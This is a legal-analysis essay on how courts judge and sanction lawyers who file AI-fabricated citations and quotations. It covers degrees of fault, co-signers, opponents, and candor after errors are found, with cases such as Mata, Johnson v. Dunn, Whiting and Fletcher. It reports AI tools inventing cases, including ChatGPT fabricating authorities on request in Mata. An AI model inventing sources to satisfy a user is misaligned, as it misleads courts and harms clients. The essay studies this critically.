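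These duties apply even when an AI draft contains no errors. A lawyer who files an accurate AI draft without checking it has ignored the committee's advice as fully as the lawyer in *Noland*, but a judge is unlikely to find out.

### False quotations from real cases

When a cited case does not exist, it is close to a logical certainty that the signer did not read it. The inference is weaker when the case is real, because the signer may have read it without checking every word of the quotation, or someone else may have attached the quotation to the wrong source, as in *Gutierrez*. Errors involving real cases are now common. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in Charlotin's database (about 42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

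In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit showed how a court can get from false quotations to a finding of carelessness. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing a drug defendant's sentence. The judges first became suspicious because the electronic file of his main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results," after an AI product sold with Westlaw. They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, though the sources themselves were real. Before drawing a conclusion, they searched other relevant authorities for the same or similar language and found none, which made a mix-up or a copying error unlikely.

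The briefs also misdescribed two decisions. One upheld the kind of sentence increase that the brief said it reversed. The brief said that in the other, the evidence did not show that the defendant had a leadership role, but the defendant had conceded that role. A typing error cannot explain these mistakes, and anyone who checked the brief against the decisions would have noticed them.

The judges issued a show-cause order requiring the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how anyone had checked them. He admitted everything, including that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours. He had never used the tool for an appeal before, and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice.

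The judges thanked him for his candor but removed him from the case, denied him any pay for the appeal, sent the opinion to the circuit's chief judge to consider discipline, and had copies sent to the trial court and the Kentucky bar. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

The six hours are a reason to keep the finding narrow, because this lawyer put effort into the brief but not into the one task that would have caught the errors. His record and admission make it more likely that *Farris* was a lapse than a habit, but they don't change the finding that he filed the briefs without properly verifying them, which is all the court needed.

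### Co-signers, supervisors and local lawyers

Rule 11 applies to everyone who signs a filing, so courts can extend a finding of carelessness to people who never used the AI tool. In *Lexos*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to find case law for a brief, and the other four signers did not know. The judge found that all five had violated Rule 11 because each signer has a duty to inquire and cannot delegate it. The judge then set penalties according to fault.

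| Signer in *Lexos* | Part in the two briefs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, from an outside firm | Used ChatGPT twice for case law and checked none of it | $5,000 fine, loss of permission to appear in the case, an order to report himself to his state regulators |
| Lead lawyer, who managed his firm | Never looked at either brief | $3,000 fine, an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
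| Senior lawyer | Worked on a different motion, was abroad on the filing date, never read either brief | $3,000 fine |
| Associate | Wrote other sections and made small edits to the drafter's work | None beyond the finding itself |
| Local lawyer | Read both briefs on the day they were due but did not check the citations | A fine |

The same finding is stronger evidence of carelessness for some signers than for others. The associate did what junior lawyers commonly do with the work of a colleague who has 30 years' experience, and the judge described his position as "untenable." If most associates would have done the same, the breach is almost no evidence that this one is less careful than his peers. There is evidence against the two senior lawyers beyond the false citations, because they put their names on briefs they had not opened and neither accepted responsibility for it.

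Both of them pointed out that their firm prohibited AI. The judge was unimpressed because there was no evidence of training or enforcement, and the ban could not bind a co-author from another firm. Under Opinion 512, managers should go beyond a ban by setting clear policies on AI, and supervisors should make sure that lawyers and staff are trained to use the tools. The judges in *Farris* similarly criticized the lawyer for leaving supervision of the AI's work to staff instead of doing it himself or giving it to another lawyer.

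Courts often let a visiting lawyer appear only alongside a member of the local bar, who vouches for the visitor's filings. Delaware's federal court goes further than most and requires a Delaware lawyer to file every paper, as the Delaware patent practice blog IP/DE explains. In one Pennsylvania case, the local lawyer had sworn to the federal district court that he would remain responsible for his visiting colleague's filings. A local lawyer's signature under these rules is partly a formality, but judges rely on it. The *Lexos* judge noted that local counsel lends a filing "a presumption of legitimacy."

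The local lawyer in *Lexos* had caught and fixed an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, and the judge held this against him because it showed that he knew how to check. The local lawyer in the November 2026 Delaware ruling that Law360 reported was not fined. Both lawyers received the briefs at the last minute and were in breach because they signed them, but the judges differed over how much to blame them.

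### Opponents who did not notice

Some judges now criticize the opposing party for missing fabricated citations. In *Noland*, the court denied the defendants' request for legal fees partly because they had not alerted it to the false quotations and seemed to have learned of them from the court's own order. The defendants had also filed no statement of what their fees were, which contributed to the refusal.

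ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes several later cases. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up an opponent's nonexistent cases. The judge said lawyers have to do a basic check of the other side's citations, but did not sanction the lawyer, who had cited nothing false himself. A California appeals court went further in a custody dispute over a dog. One side cited two fake cases in a letter, and the other side's lawyer failed to notice and drafted a proposed order that relied on them, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on the fake cases was an error, but held that that lawyer's client had lost the right to complain about it.

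The dog case is different because the lawyer drafted that order herself, putting the fake cases into it and offering it to a judge. She therefore had the same reason to read them as any other lawyer who cites a case. A lawyer who fails to notice fake cases in someone else's filing has not certified them. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope."

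The inference is also weak as evidence. Fabricated citations look normal to anyone who reads only the brief, so many careful people miss them. The defendants in *Noland* apparently missed 21 false quotations in one brief, and the trial judge in the dog case missed the fakes too. The local lawyer in *Lexos* read both briefs in full and said that none of the citations caught his attention. But opponents who look up the sources can find the fakes quickly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants identified fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. Failing to notice fakes shows that a lawyer did not look up the citations, and until recently many lawyers looked up only those that seemed wrong.

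### When the tool was a legal research product

Products sold for legal research hallucinate too often to support a lawyer's argument that trusting one was reasonable. A lawyer might make that argument because much of the public warning about AI has concerned general chatbots, and especially if the seller advertised the product as free of hallucinations. Demir cites a preregistered 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. In an earlier study, general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58%.

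*Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 in January 2026 over eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools." In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in New York in October 2026, the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

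A lawyer's choice of tool can affect the degree of blame but not whether there was a breach. Trusting an established research service is a more understandable mistake than trusting a free chatbot. Ignorance of the tool does not help the lawyer, and the *Lexos* judge even counted it against the drafter that he had used a tool he did not understand.

### What automated checkers miss

The lawyer in *Noland* had AI programs check his briefs, and lawyers today can buy or build much better checkers. Whether using one amounts to care depends on what it catches. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and gave AI models search tools to find them. The system built on GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misstated holdings and 53% of wrong page numbers, but about six in ten of the passages it flagged were not planted errors. The share of false alarms would be larger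 in ordinary briefs, because errors are rarer there than in the test, where half the excerpts contained one. A system using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, raised far fewer false alarms but caught only 63% of all planted errors.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of a cited source and asked whether it supported the claim. The fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations that Verma had replaced with an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the right topic. Wrong page numbers are among the least serious errors, but catching them, like catching a misused case, requires telling whether a passage supports a claim or only discusses the same subject.

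Newer models still make citation errors. In October 2026, Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings for the case it cited. When none of the listed holdings was correct, six chatbot-style models chose one between 38% and 86% of the time, even though they could answer "none." These models ran at low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. Accepting an answer only when two different models agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of items to 9.4%.

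Software can now easily flag most nonexistent cases, so a brief that still contains one is stronger evidence of carelessness than it was in 2023. As checkers spread, citing a real case that does not quite support the point will become weaker evidence of carelessness by comparison, because that error can get past a lawyer who ran a good checker and followed up every warning. That lawyer has still fallen short of the rule in *Noland*, which requires lawyers to personally read what they cite, but has been far more careful than someone who checked nothing. Courts should recognize that difference when they set the penalty.

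### People without lawyers

In *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma states that under Rule 11, both lawyers and people who represent themselves certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry. The Pennsylvania judge who rejected the excuse about rushing said the same of "every attorney and pro se litigant" (a pro se litigant is a person without a lawyer).

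In practice, courts make allowances for people who represent themselves. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the judge held that a self-represented man's fictitious citations were sanctionable, but noted that Delaware judges traditionally allow such people "some degree of latitude" as long as this does not impose on the other side. The man had wrongly insisted that he had confirmed all his citations, according to a summary by the law firm Morris James (2025). Latitude for inexperience doesn't naturally cover that false claim, because telling a judge accurately what one did takes no legal training.

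Courts have good reasons to allow some latitude in how people check citations. Liu and colleagues found that 132 genuine citations in their test set returned no results in CourtListener, the main free database of US decisions. One of the weaker AI models marked about two-thirds of these as fake, and a person could easily make the same mistake. Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so a tribunal there could reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search," but an American judge cannot assume that.

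Lack of access is only a partial excuse, though, because a person who can't find a case can leave it out. Not knowing that AI invents cases is a better excuse, but only until a judge warns the person. A second fake citation after the warning is much stronger evidence of carelessness than the first.

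## When courts treat unchecked AI use as bad faith

A court can usually punish a careless lawyer under Rule 11, but many of the heaviest penalties require bad faith. Judges have found bad faith when lawyers lied about fake citations, or suspected that citations were fake and avoided confirming it. Some judges now also find it when lawyers suspected nothing but never checked.

### The ladder of mental states

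Courts decide how much to blame a person by what that person knew or believed. A lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing may be found anything from careless to deliberately deceitful, and the available penalties increase with the level of blame.

| Mental state | What it means for a lawyer who files a fake case | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The lawyer took less care than a competent lawyer would | In England, an order to pay the costs that the lawyer's conduct wasted |
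| Objective unreasonableness | No reasonable lawyer would have filed the paper, whatever this one believed | Usually, Rule 11 sanctions; in a frivolous US federal appeal, an order to pay the other side's costs and fees |
| Recklessness | The lawyer knew of a serious risk that the case was fake and filed it anyway | In England, a breach of a barrister's duty not to mislead the court; in some US courts, sanctions under inherent authority if the recklessness was extreme |
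| Conscious avoidance | The lawyer strongly suspected that the case was fake and avoided finding out | Sanctions under a US court's inherent authority |
| Intent | The lawyer knew that the case was fake and wanted the court to rely on it | All of these, and contempt of court; in England, also prosecution for perverting the course of justice, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment |

Negligence and objective unreasonableness overlap almost entirely. In the United States, the most important distinction is between these two and bad faith, because courts generally must find bad faith to impose sanctions under their inherent authority. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court treated this authority as necessary for courts to function. Judges can use it to punish misconduct that no written rule covers, and they have used it to fine lawyers, remove them from cases and dismiss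 claims. The Court told judges to use it with restraint and ordinarily to rely on the written rules when those are adequate.

### Conscious avoidance in *Mata*, honest error in *Cohen*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023) punished two New York lawyers for citing fake cases from ChatGPT in a lawsuit against an airline. One lawyer researched and wrote the brief, and the other signed it because the author was not admitted to that court. The airline's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and the judge ordered the signer to produce copies. The author compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and the signer swore to them. By then the author had searched for one of the decisions himself and failed to find it.

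Sloppy research alone "would merely have been objectively unreasonable," the judge wrote, but the lawyer who wrote the filing knew facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, and he avoided confirming it. Someone who was only negligent, foolish or mistaken, or who actually believed the cases were real, does not meet the legal test for conscious avoidance.

The judge also based his finding of bad faith on the lawyers' false statements. The author had said that ChatGPT merely supplemented his research, when it was the source of all his substantive arguments. The signer had obtained extra time by claiming to be on vacation, when the author was the one away. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. If they had admitted the problem soon after the airline raised it, he wrote, the record "would look quite different."

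The signer had read none of the cases cited in the brief, and the judge also held that signing it without any inquiry was itself bad faith. If that were the general rule, most unchecked AI use would be bad faith.

In *United States v. Cohen*, decided nine months later in the same court, the lawyer had also not looked up the fake cases, but Judge Furman found at most "extreme carelessness, not intentional bad faith." He noted that sanctions under a court's inherent authority require clear and convincing evidence that a lawyer knowingly misled the court or knowingly failed to correct a false statement. The two rulings are easier to reconcile given why each lawyer trusted the citations. The lawyer in *Cohen* thought they came from a renowned trial lawyer. The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata* trusted a colleague of 25 years, but knew that the colleague did not practice in federal court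 and that the firm's research tools were limited.

In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) similarly attribute the sanctions in *Mata* to the lawyers' persistence after judges had questioned the cases they had cited, and read *Cohen* to mean that a failure to verify does not automatically bring sanctions. Later courts cite *Mata* more broadly, often for its list of the harms that fake opinions cause, and some have found bad faith without any evidence that the lawyer suspected a problem.

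### How the Sixth Circuit reasoned in *Whiting*

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), three judges of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Tennessee, sanctioned two lawyers over appeals that grew out of a dispute at a city fireworks show. The judges counted more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact, leaving out anything that might have been a typing error or sloppiness. In a show-cause order, they had asked who wrote the briefs, whether generative AI was involved and how anyone had checked the citations. The lawyers answered none of the questions and called the order void because a clerk had signed it.

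The judges first used Rule 38 of the federal appellate rules, which lets a court make the losing side pay for a frivolous appeal and does not require intent. An appeal is frivolous "as filed" when no argument could win it, and "as argued" when the arguments made are baseless, even if better ones were available. The judges found these appeals frivolous as argued because the briefs relied on invented law and one misrepresented the record.

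But Rule 38 covers only costs and fees, and the judges also wanted to impose fines, so they turned to their inherent authority and applied a three-part test for bad faith. The test requires that the case was meritless at least in part, that the lawyer knew or should have known this, and that the lawyer had an improper motive.

The judges' finding on merit holds because the test requires only that part of the case be meritless. The argument in one brief that the trial judge had imposed sanctions without notice was clearly meritless, since the city had filed a motion asking for them. The judges relied instead on their finding that the appeals were frivolous as argued. That does not make an appeal meritless, and the judges themselves thought that some real case law might have supported reversal.

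On the question of knowledge, the judges reasoned that any reasonable lawyer should know that a case is meritless if its only authority "is a figment of imagination." But the fakes were not the only authority, since the judges had already acknowledged that some of the cited cases existed and some of the legal points were sound. A lawyer who wrongly believes that a cited case is real also has no reason to think that the argument lacks support. The finding still holds because "should have known" is enough and anyone who had looked up the cases would have known, but this means the test measures only carelessness here.

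That leaves motive as the way to tell a dishonest lawyer from a careless one. The judges found that the lawyers had tried to force a result they "could not obtain under the applicable law." Fake citations do not establish this, because lawyers who think their citations are real are trying to win under the law as they understand it. Everyone who loses an appeal has also sought a result that the law turned out not to allow.

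The judges also pointed to the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves, which is better evidence. The strongest evidence of motive is the judges' description, elsewhere in the opinion, of a coordinated, five-year effort to harass the city with claims the lawyers knew were meritless. Tennessee's highest court had publicly censured one of the lawyers in 2017 for a lack of candor, and in August 2025 a trial court had suspended the other for five years for lying in one of the cases under appeal.

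The record therefore supports the finding of bad faith, but the passage that applies the test relies on little of it. Apart from the sentence about the refusal to explain, that passage would also describe a lawyer with a clean record who had failed to check a brief. Because the opinion is published, it binds later panels of the same court, and one of them could quote the passage against such a lawyer.

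### Punishment without a finding of AI use

The judges in *Whiting* never found that AI had produced the citations. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog (2026) infers that they did not know whether it had, because the lawyers had not seriously answered the question. In another appeal, described in Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026), the court merely suspected AI use when it sanctioned the lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline.

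As *Gutierrez* showed, the tool a lawyer used hardly matters to whether they were careless. It matters much more to intent, and evidence of AI use often helps the lawyer. A person can pass on two dozen fake cases from a chatbot without realizing it, but could hardly invent them by hand without knowing they were fake. A lawyer who refuses to say whether AI was involved gives up the most plausible innocent explanation.

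### Whether a fake case means a weak argument

In a footnote in *Whiting*, Bush also quotes earlier rulings to note that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports what the user wants. A fake citation could therefore suggest that an appeal was hopeless from the start, but the judges declined to draw that conclusion about these appeals.

The facts of *Mata* fit the idea well. The lawyer wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and asked ChatGPT for cases that said so, then for more. According to Castel, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Other cases do not fit. In *Cohen*, the fake cases supported the uncontroversial point that judges sometimes end supervised release early, and the defendant's other lawyer cited many real decisions for it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, real authorities supported the same points as the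 fakes. Even in *Whiting*, one false reference supported a correct statement about how appeals courts review sanctions, which a real decision with the same case name confirms.

Restrepo and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the idea. They reduce a language model to a single simplified component and use short lists of numbers to represent facts, sound law, unsettled questions and fabrications. They conclude that an unsettled question pulls the model toward fabrication, but their arithmetic suggests otherwise. In their example, the model produces six units of sound law before its first fabrication. Without the two prompt units that represent the unsettled question, it produces only two units of sound law before fabricating. In this model, the run of sound text causes the switch.

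A fake citation may still be a reason to look harder at an argument. Judges can then search for real authority themselves, after which the fake citation is almost no further help in judging whether the argument is weak.

### Extreme carelessness as bad faith in *Johnson v. Dunn*

The Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) went further than *Mata*, because the judge found bad faith in three lawyers without finding that any of them suspected the citations were false. Their two discovery motions, which concerned the exchange of evidence before trial, contained five false citations from ChatGPT. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, and Alabama's candor rule forbids only knowing misstatements, so the judge could rely only on the court's inherent authority to sanction the lawyers. In the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Alabama, simple recklessness is not enough to use that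 authority. Without direct evidence of bad faith, the conduct must be so egregious that "it could only be committed in bad faith."

The case against the partner who had used ChatGPT relied on his firm's warnings about AI. In June 2023, the firm's general counsel emailed every lawyer to warn that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate. The firm required lawyers to get permission to use such tools for research and to check the results fully. He admitted breaking the policy, and the judge called his conduct "recklessness in the extreme" and "tantamount to bad faith."

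He was reckless on those facts, since he had been told about exactly this danger. It is less clear that he could only have acted in bad faith. A lawyer who means to check a citation and forgets is careless but not dishonest, and the judge did not explain how she ruled out that possibility.

His two colleagues did not know he had used AI, so warnings about AI are weak evidence of what they were thinking. The judge relied instead on their habits. The lawyer who filed the motions said he did not typically check citations added by his superiors. The head of the practice group assumed other people had checked them, and within hours of the show-cause order he asked to be excused from the hearing. Routinely skipping the check is worse than forgetting it once, but neither man had a particular reason to suspect these five citations, so their conduct was not conscious avoidance as *Mata* defines it.

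The judge said the filing lawyer's conduct would have been "a textbook Rule 11 violation" in any other kind of motion. As she understood Rule 11, it would not have required her to find bad faith. In both *Johnson* and *Whiting*, because of gaps in the written rules, judges turned to a power that requires a finding of bad faith, and they made that finding. An employer or licensing board that reads "bad faith" in such a ruling should look at the facts behind it before concluding that the lawyer was dishonest.

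The same court has since relied on *Johnson* in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell USA* (2026), a case against a lawyer who admitted a "lack of diligence" over quotations that AI had invented. The court repeated that fake authority calls for a serious sanction. By contrast, the judge in a 2026 order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy emphasized deception. The judge refused to attribute months of misconduct to negligence "or even recklessness" and based the finding of bad faith on false statements and a refusal to accept responsibility.

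### The threshold for contempt in England

English courts can respond to carelessness without treating it as dishonesty. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v Haringey*, ruled on two cases in which lawyers had put false citations before the High Court of England and Wales. A court can order negligent lawyers to pay wasted costs, and it will usually refer a false citation to the lawyer's regulator, whatever its origin. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the person knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true.

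A lawyer who sincerely believed a chatbot was a search engine would not be in contempt, even if that belief was foolish. The judges also treat whether a contempt may have been committed as a separate question from whether to start proceedings.

In one of the two cases, a barrister denied that AI was responsible for the fake citations. According to *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025), the judges decided that her conduct met the threshold for contempt but did not start proceedings, partly because she was junior, there were questions about her supervision, and her regulator was already involved. They found that the solicitor who had instructed her had not acted deliberately, ruled out contempt proceedings against him, and referred him to his regulator too.

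### Whether ignorance is still an excuse

Some lawyers and judges argue that, after more than three years of publicity, failing to check AI output is now reckless by definition. They reason that everyone in the profession knows AI invents cases, so anyone who files its citations unchecked has knowingly taken the risk. Sharp wrote in 2025 that the risks "are now well known" and listed warnings that English professional bodies had issued since October 2023. Restrepo and colleagues argue that, since 2024, American ethics guidance has made it harder for lawyers to defend themselves by saying they were unaware. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule in November 2026 requiring human review of every filing that uses AI.

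Publicity about AI errors proves that a lawyer should have known of the risk, which is enough for negligence, but recklessness requires that the lawyer actually knew. Because warnings have spread, a lawyer's claim to have missed them all is less believable in late 2026 than it was in earlier cases. In March 2024, Furman called it "surprising" that the defendant in *Cohen* had mistaken Google Bard for a search engine, given the press coverage and Google's on-screen warnings, but he believed him. Pfefferkorn's 2025 study found that many of the lawyers caught with invented citations had not known that AI makes them up.

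Some warnings are much better evidence of knowledge than others. A lawyer may have missed the news coverage or an ethics opinion, but is less likely to have missed an email from the firm's general counsel. The least ambiguous warning is a brief like the one in *Mata*, in which the other side listed seven cases it could not find. A lawyer who defends the citations after reading that brief can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem.

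A lawyer can also know about the general danger without knowing that a particular brief is probably wrong. At the error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for the 2024 release of GPT-4o, a brief with twenty unchecked citations would have only about a one in five chance of containing a bad one, if the errors were independent. The chance would be far higher with GPT-5.1. A lawyer who had used the older model could know its error rate and still reasonably expect the brief to have no bad citations. Filing it unchecked would be reckless, but it would not be conscious avoidance.

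The same publicity makes deliberate fabrication less likely, because opponents and judges now look for fake cases and anyone who files one on purpose is more likely to be caught than in 2023. So although the warnings have made failing to check more blameworthy, they have also given observers less reason to suspect a lie.

### Honest mistakes and harsh penalties

Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, a law professor, think that courts have started to punish honest mistakes as misconduct. In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), they accept that the sanction in *Johnson v. Dunn* was deserved but question whether the lawyers' conduct amounted to bad faith. They argue that failing to check a citation is not corrupt just because checking is easy. People plan to check later and run out of time, or each member of a team assumes that someone else has done it.

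They also find the penalties inconsistent. Besides the public reprimand and removal, the three lawyers in *Johnson* had to send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. Five days earlier, a bankruptcy judge in *In re Martin* had punished similar conduct with a $5,500 fine and required training. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a retired judge was handling part of the case as special master. After a question from him, lawyers removed two false citations from their brief but left others in. He ordered their firms to pay about $31,000 and sanctioned none of the lawyers individually.

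The special master in *Lacey* also denied the client the evidence the brief had requested, so the ruling was not lenient in every respect. The range of penalties has not narrowed since. In November 2026 a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 in sanctions, Law360 reported, while a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

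To make penalties more consistent, Artigliere and Hamilton propose that judges rate four things as low, medium or high: the harm done, each lawyer's culpability, the steps taken to put things right, and the need for deterrence. Only several high ratings would justify removing a lawyer from a case or referring them to the bar. Artigliere and Hamilton suggest the test might have led to lighter penalties in *Johnson*, varying among the three lawyers. They point out that the motions did not misstate the law and that the firm had arranged a review of 2,400 citations in 330 filings, which found no other fabrications. The review is good evidence that fake citations were rare at the firm, but it does not establish that the lawyers usually checked their citations, because those supplied by careful colleagues would have been real even if unchecked.

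The judge in *Johnson* had already answered the point about harm. She called the existence of real authority "a stroke of pure luck" and reasoned that leniency on that basis would tempt lawyers who feel sure of their conclusions to use AI without checking. This is a good reply because a lawyer who has not checked does not know whether real authority exists.

Fake citations also cause problems even when a court catches them. The judges in *Whiting* had to verify every citation themselves. In *Mata*, the team defending the lawyers accidentally listed three of the fake cases as authorities in a brief about the sanctions, then caught the mistake.

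Her argument from deterrence has weaker support. She wrote that if fines and public embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite." But the number of cases also depends on how many lawyers use AI, and it kept rising after her own, much harsher order of July 2025. The UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases involving AI errors in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. Charlotin's worldwide count fell later in 2026, but he credits mostly better tools. Nobody has separated the effect of severe sanctions from the effect of better software.

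Even if severe penalties deter careless filing, that is a reason to punish carelessness more heavily, but it has no bearing on whether a particular lawyer acted in bad faith. Rule-makers could extend Rule 11 to false statements of law in discovery motions and allow fines under Rule 38. Judges could then impose a substantial penalty for an unchecked brief without having to find its author dishonest.

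## How courts judge what lawyers say after the error is found

The best evidence of a lawyer's honesty usually comes after someone finds the false citations. A lawyer may file a brief in haste, sincerely believing that an invented case is real. Once an opponent or a judge points out the problem, the lawyer knows that the case is fake and who wrote the brief and how, and usually has days to decide what to say, so ignorance or haste seldom explains a false answer.

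A false account of the error is weaker evidence of dishonesty if honest lawyers often give one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 lawyers who file fake citations are willing to deceive a judge about it. If 60% of those 10 and 3% of the other 90 give a false account, then a false account raises the chance that a lawyer is willing to deceive from 10% to about 69%. But if fright, poor memory or confusion about software leads 15% of the honest lawyers to give a false account, the chance rises only to about 31%.

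Admitting the error is weaker evidence, because dishonest lawyers also gain by admitting an error once it is public. If 80% of honest lawyers and 30% of dishonest ones admit it at once, an admission lowers the chance that a lawyer is dishonest only from 10% to 4%.

### The questions in *Fletcher v. Experian*

*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) describes in detail how three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, tested a lawyer's answers. A trial judge had ordered a lawyer and his firm to pay about $33,000 for suing without investigating their client's claims. The firm appealed and won, but its reply brief, signed only by the lawyer's colleague, contained 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements of law or fact. The brief cited one decision as reversing a sanctions award that the decision had upheld.

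In December 2025 the judges ordered the colleague to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. She replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and had believed they were accurate. The judges did not believe this and sent her more questions.

| What the judges asked | What the lawyer answered | What the judges concluded |
|---|---|---|
| When did she learn of the errors? | When she received the show-cause order | They had no reason to doubt this |
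| Which public versions of the cases led to the errors? | Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex | Not credible. Google Scholar has no case summaries, the summaries on the next three sites did not contain the false passages, and the last two are generative AI products |
| Did she use AI, and how did she verify the citations? | She used it only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs | Not credible. She described no steps for verifying her factual claims, so they concluded that she had taken none |
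| How did public sources cause errors about the record of her own case? | She did not explain | Her account left two misstatements unexplained |
| How did summaries lead to false quotations? | She mistook paraphrases for the courts' own words | She did not identify a single such summary, and they could not find one |

The judges relied mostly on things anyone could look up. The question about the record was especially revealing because a bad case summary on a website could not have caused the brief's mistakes about it. The brief said that an opponent had never served a formal Rule 11 motion, when the opponent had, and it quoted words that were not in that opponent's brief. The lawyer's account would therefore have been incomplete even if she had produced the summaries.

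Some of the judges' other inferences are weaker. They faulted her for not mentioning AI in her first response, but the part of their order they quoted asked how she had verified the brief, not which tools she had used. Leaving AI out of that answer is less telling than blaming websites that did not contain the errors. The judges also thought she had probably used AI to write the response itself, but gave no reason.

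The court fined her $2,500 under its general powers to discipline lawyers. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed "lesser sanctions" if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. An earlier Fifth Circuit ruling allows a mere admonition for an unintentional first offense by a lawyer who has already apologized, but this was not her first offense. In June 2025, about three months before she filed the reply brief, a magistrate judge in Texas found that she had acted recklessly in another case. She had sworn that her firm was reinforcing diligence and candor, and the judge trusted that she had learned their importance.

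In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit also linked the penalty to candor in an immigration appeal, *LNU v. Blanche*. Three judges sanctioned two lawyers for nonexistent cases and false quotations in a brief, and for not being candid about the role of AI. The lawyers had blamed typing errors and repeatedly denied that AI was responsible, before conceding it was "probable" that their brief writers had used it without permission. The judges fined each lawyer $2,500, suspended both from practicing in that court for six months and required them to disclose any AI use for two years. If the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologized when they first moved to correct the brief, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted," according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*.

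### Prompt admission

*Wadsworth v. Walmart* is a Wyoming case that a Massachusetts judge later held against the supervising lawyer. On February 6, 2025, the Wyoming judge asked three lawyers to account for a pretrial motion in which eight of the nine cited cases appeared to be fake. Four days later, in *Plaintiffs' Response to Court's Order to Show Cause* (2025), they conceded that the cases "were not legitimate" and said their firm's own AI platform had invented them.

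According to *Office of Bar Counsel*, a commentary from Wyoming's lawyer discipline office, the drafter admitted relying on the platform. The other two lawyers had not seen the motion before it was filed under their names, and the supervising lawyer contacted the defense as soon as he learned of the problem. The lawyers also withdrew the motions, paid their opponents' fees and added safeguards, according to Midpage's summary, *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025).

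Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* (2025) reported that a judge acknowledged the lawyers' "remedial steps, transparency and apologetic sentiments" but still sanctioned them. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the drafter lost permission to appear in the case and paid $3,000, and the others paid $1,000 each.

The judge already knew that the cases did not exist, so the lawyers lost nothing by admitting it. They gave better evidence of honesty by telling him facts he did not know that reflected badly on them, including that two of the three had put their names to a motion they had not read.

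In *Kattom v. Bondi* (Edwards, 2026), a lawyer had one night to stop the government from deporting a client, and used ChatGPT to draft the legal argument, which cited nonexistent cases. He told the judge he had never used generative AI before but had known it could fabricate authority. He could have claimed not to know, as many lawyers do, which the judge would have had trouble disproving. His admission made him look reckless as well as careless. He also asked for a $1,000 sanction. The judge commended his candor, imposed exactly that sum, and barred his firm from paying it for him.

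Lawyers who promptly correct an error sometimes avoid a sanction. In *Nguy v. Jabil*, a magistrate judge in California declined to sanction a lawyer who had promptly replaced a brief containing an apparently fake citation, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock*, a federal judge in Oregon was satisfied when a firm promptly acknowledged two fake citations and voluntarily made amends, according to *Parade of Horribles* on NWSidebar, the Washington State Bar Association's blog.

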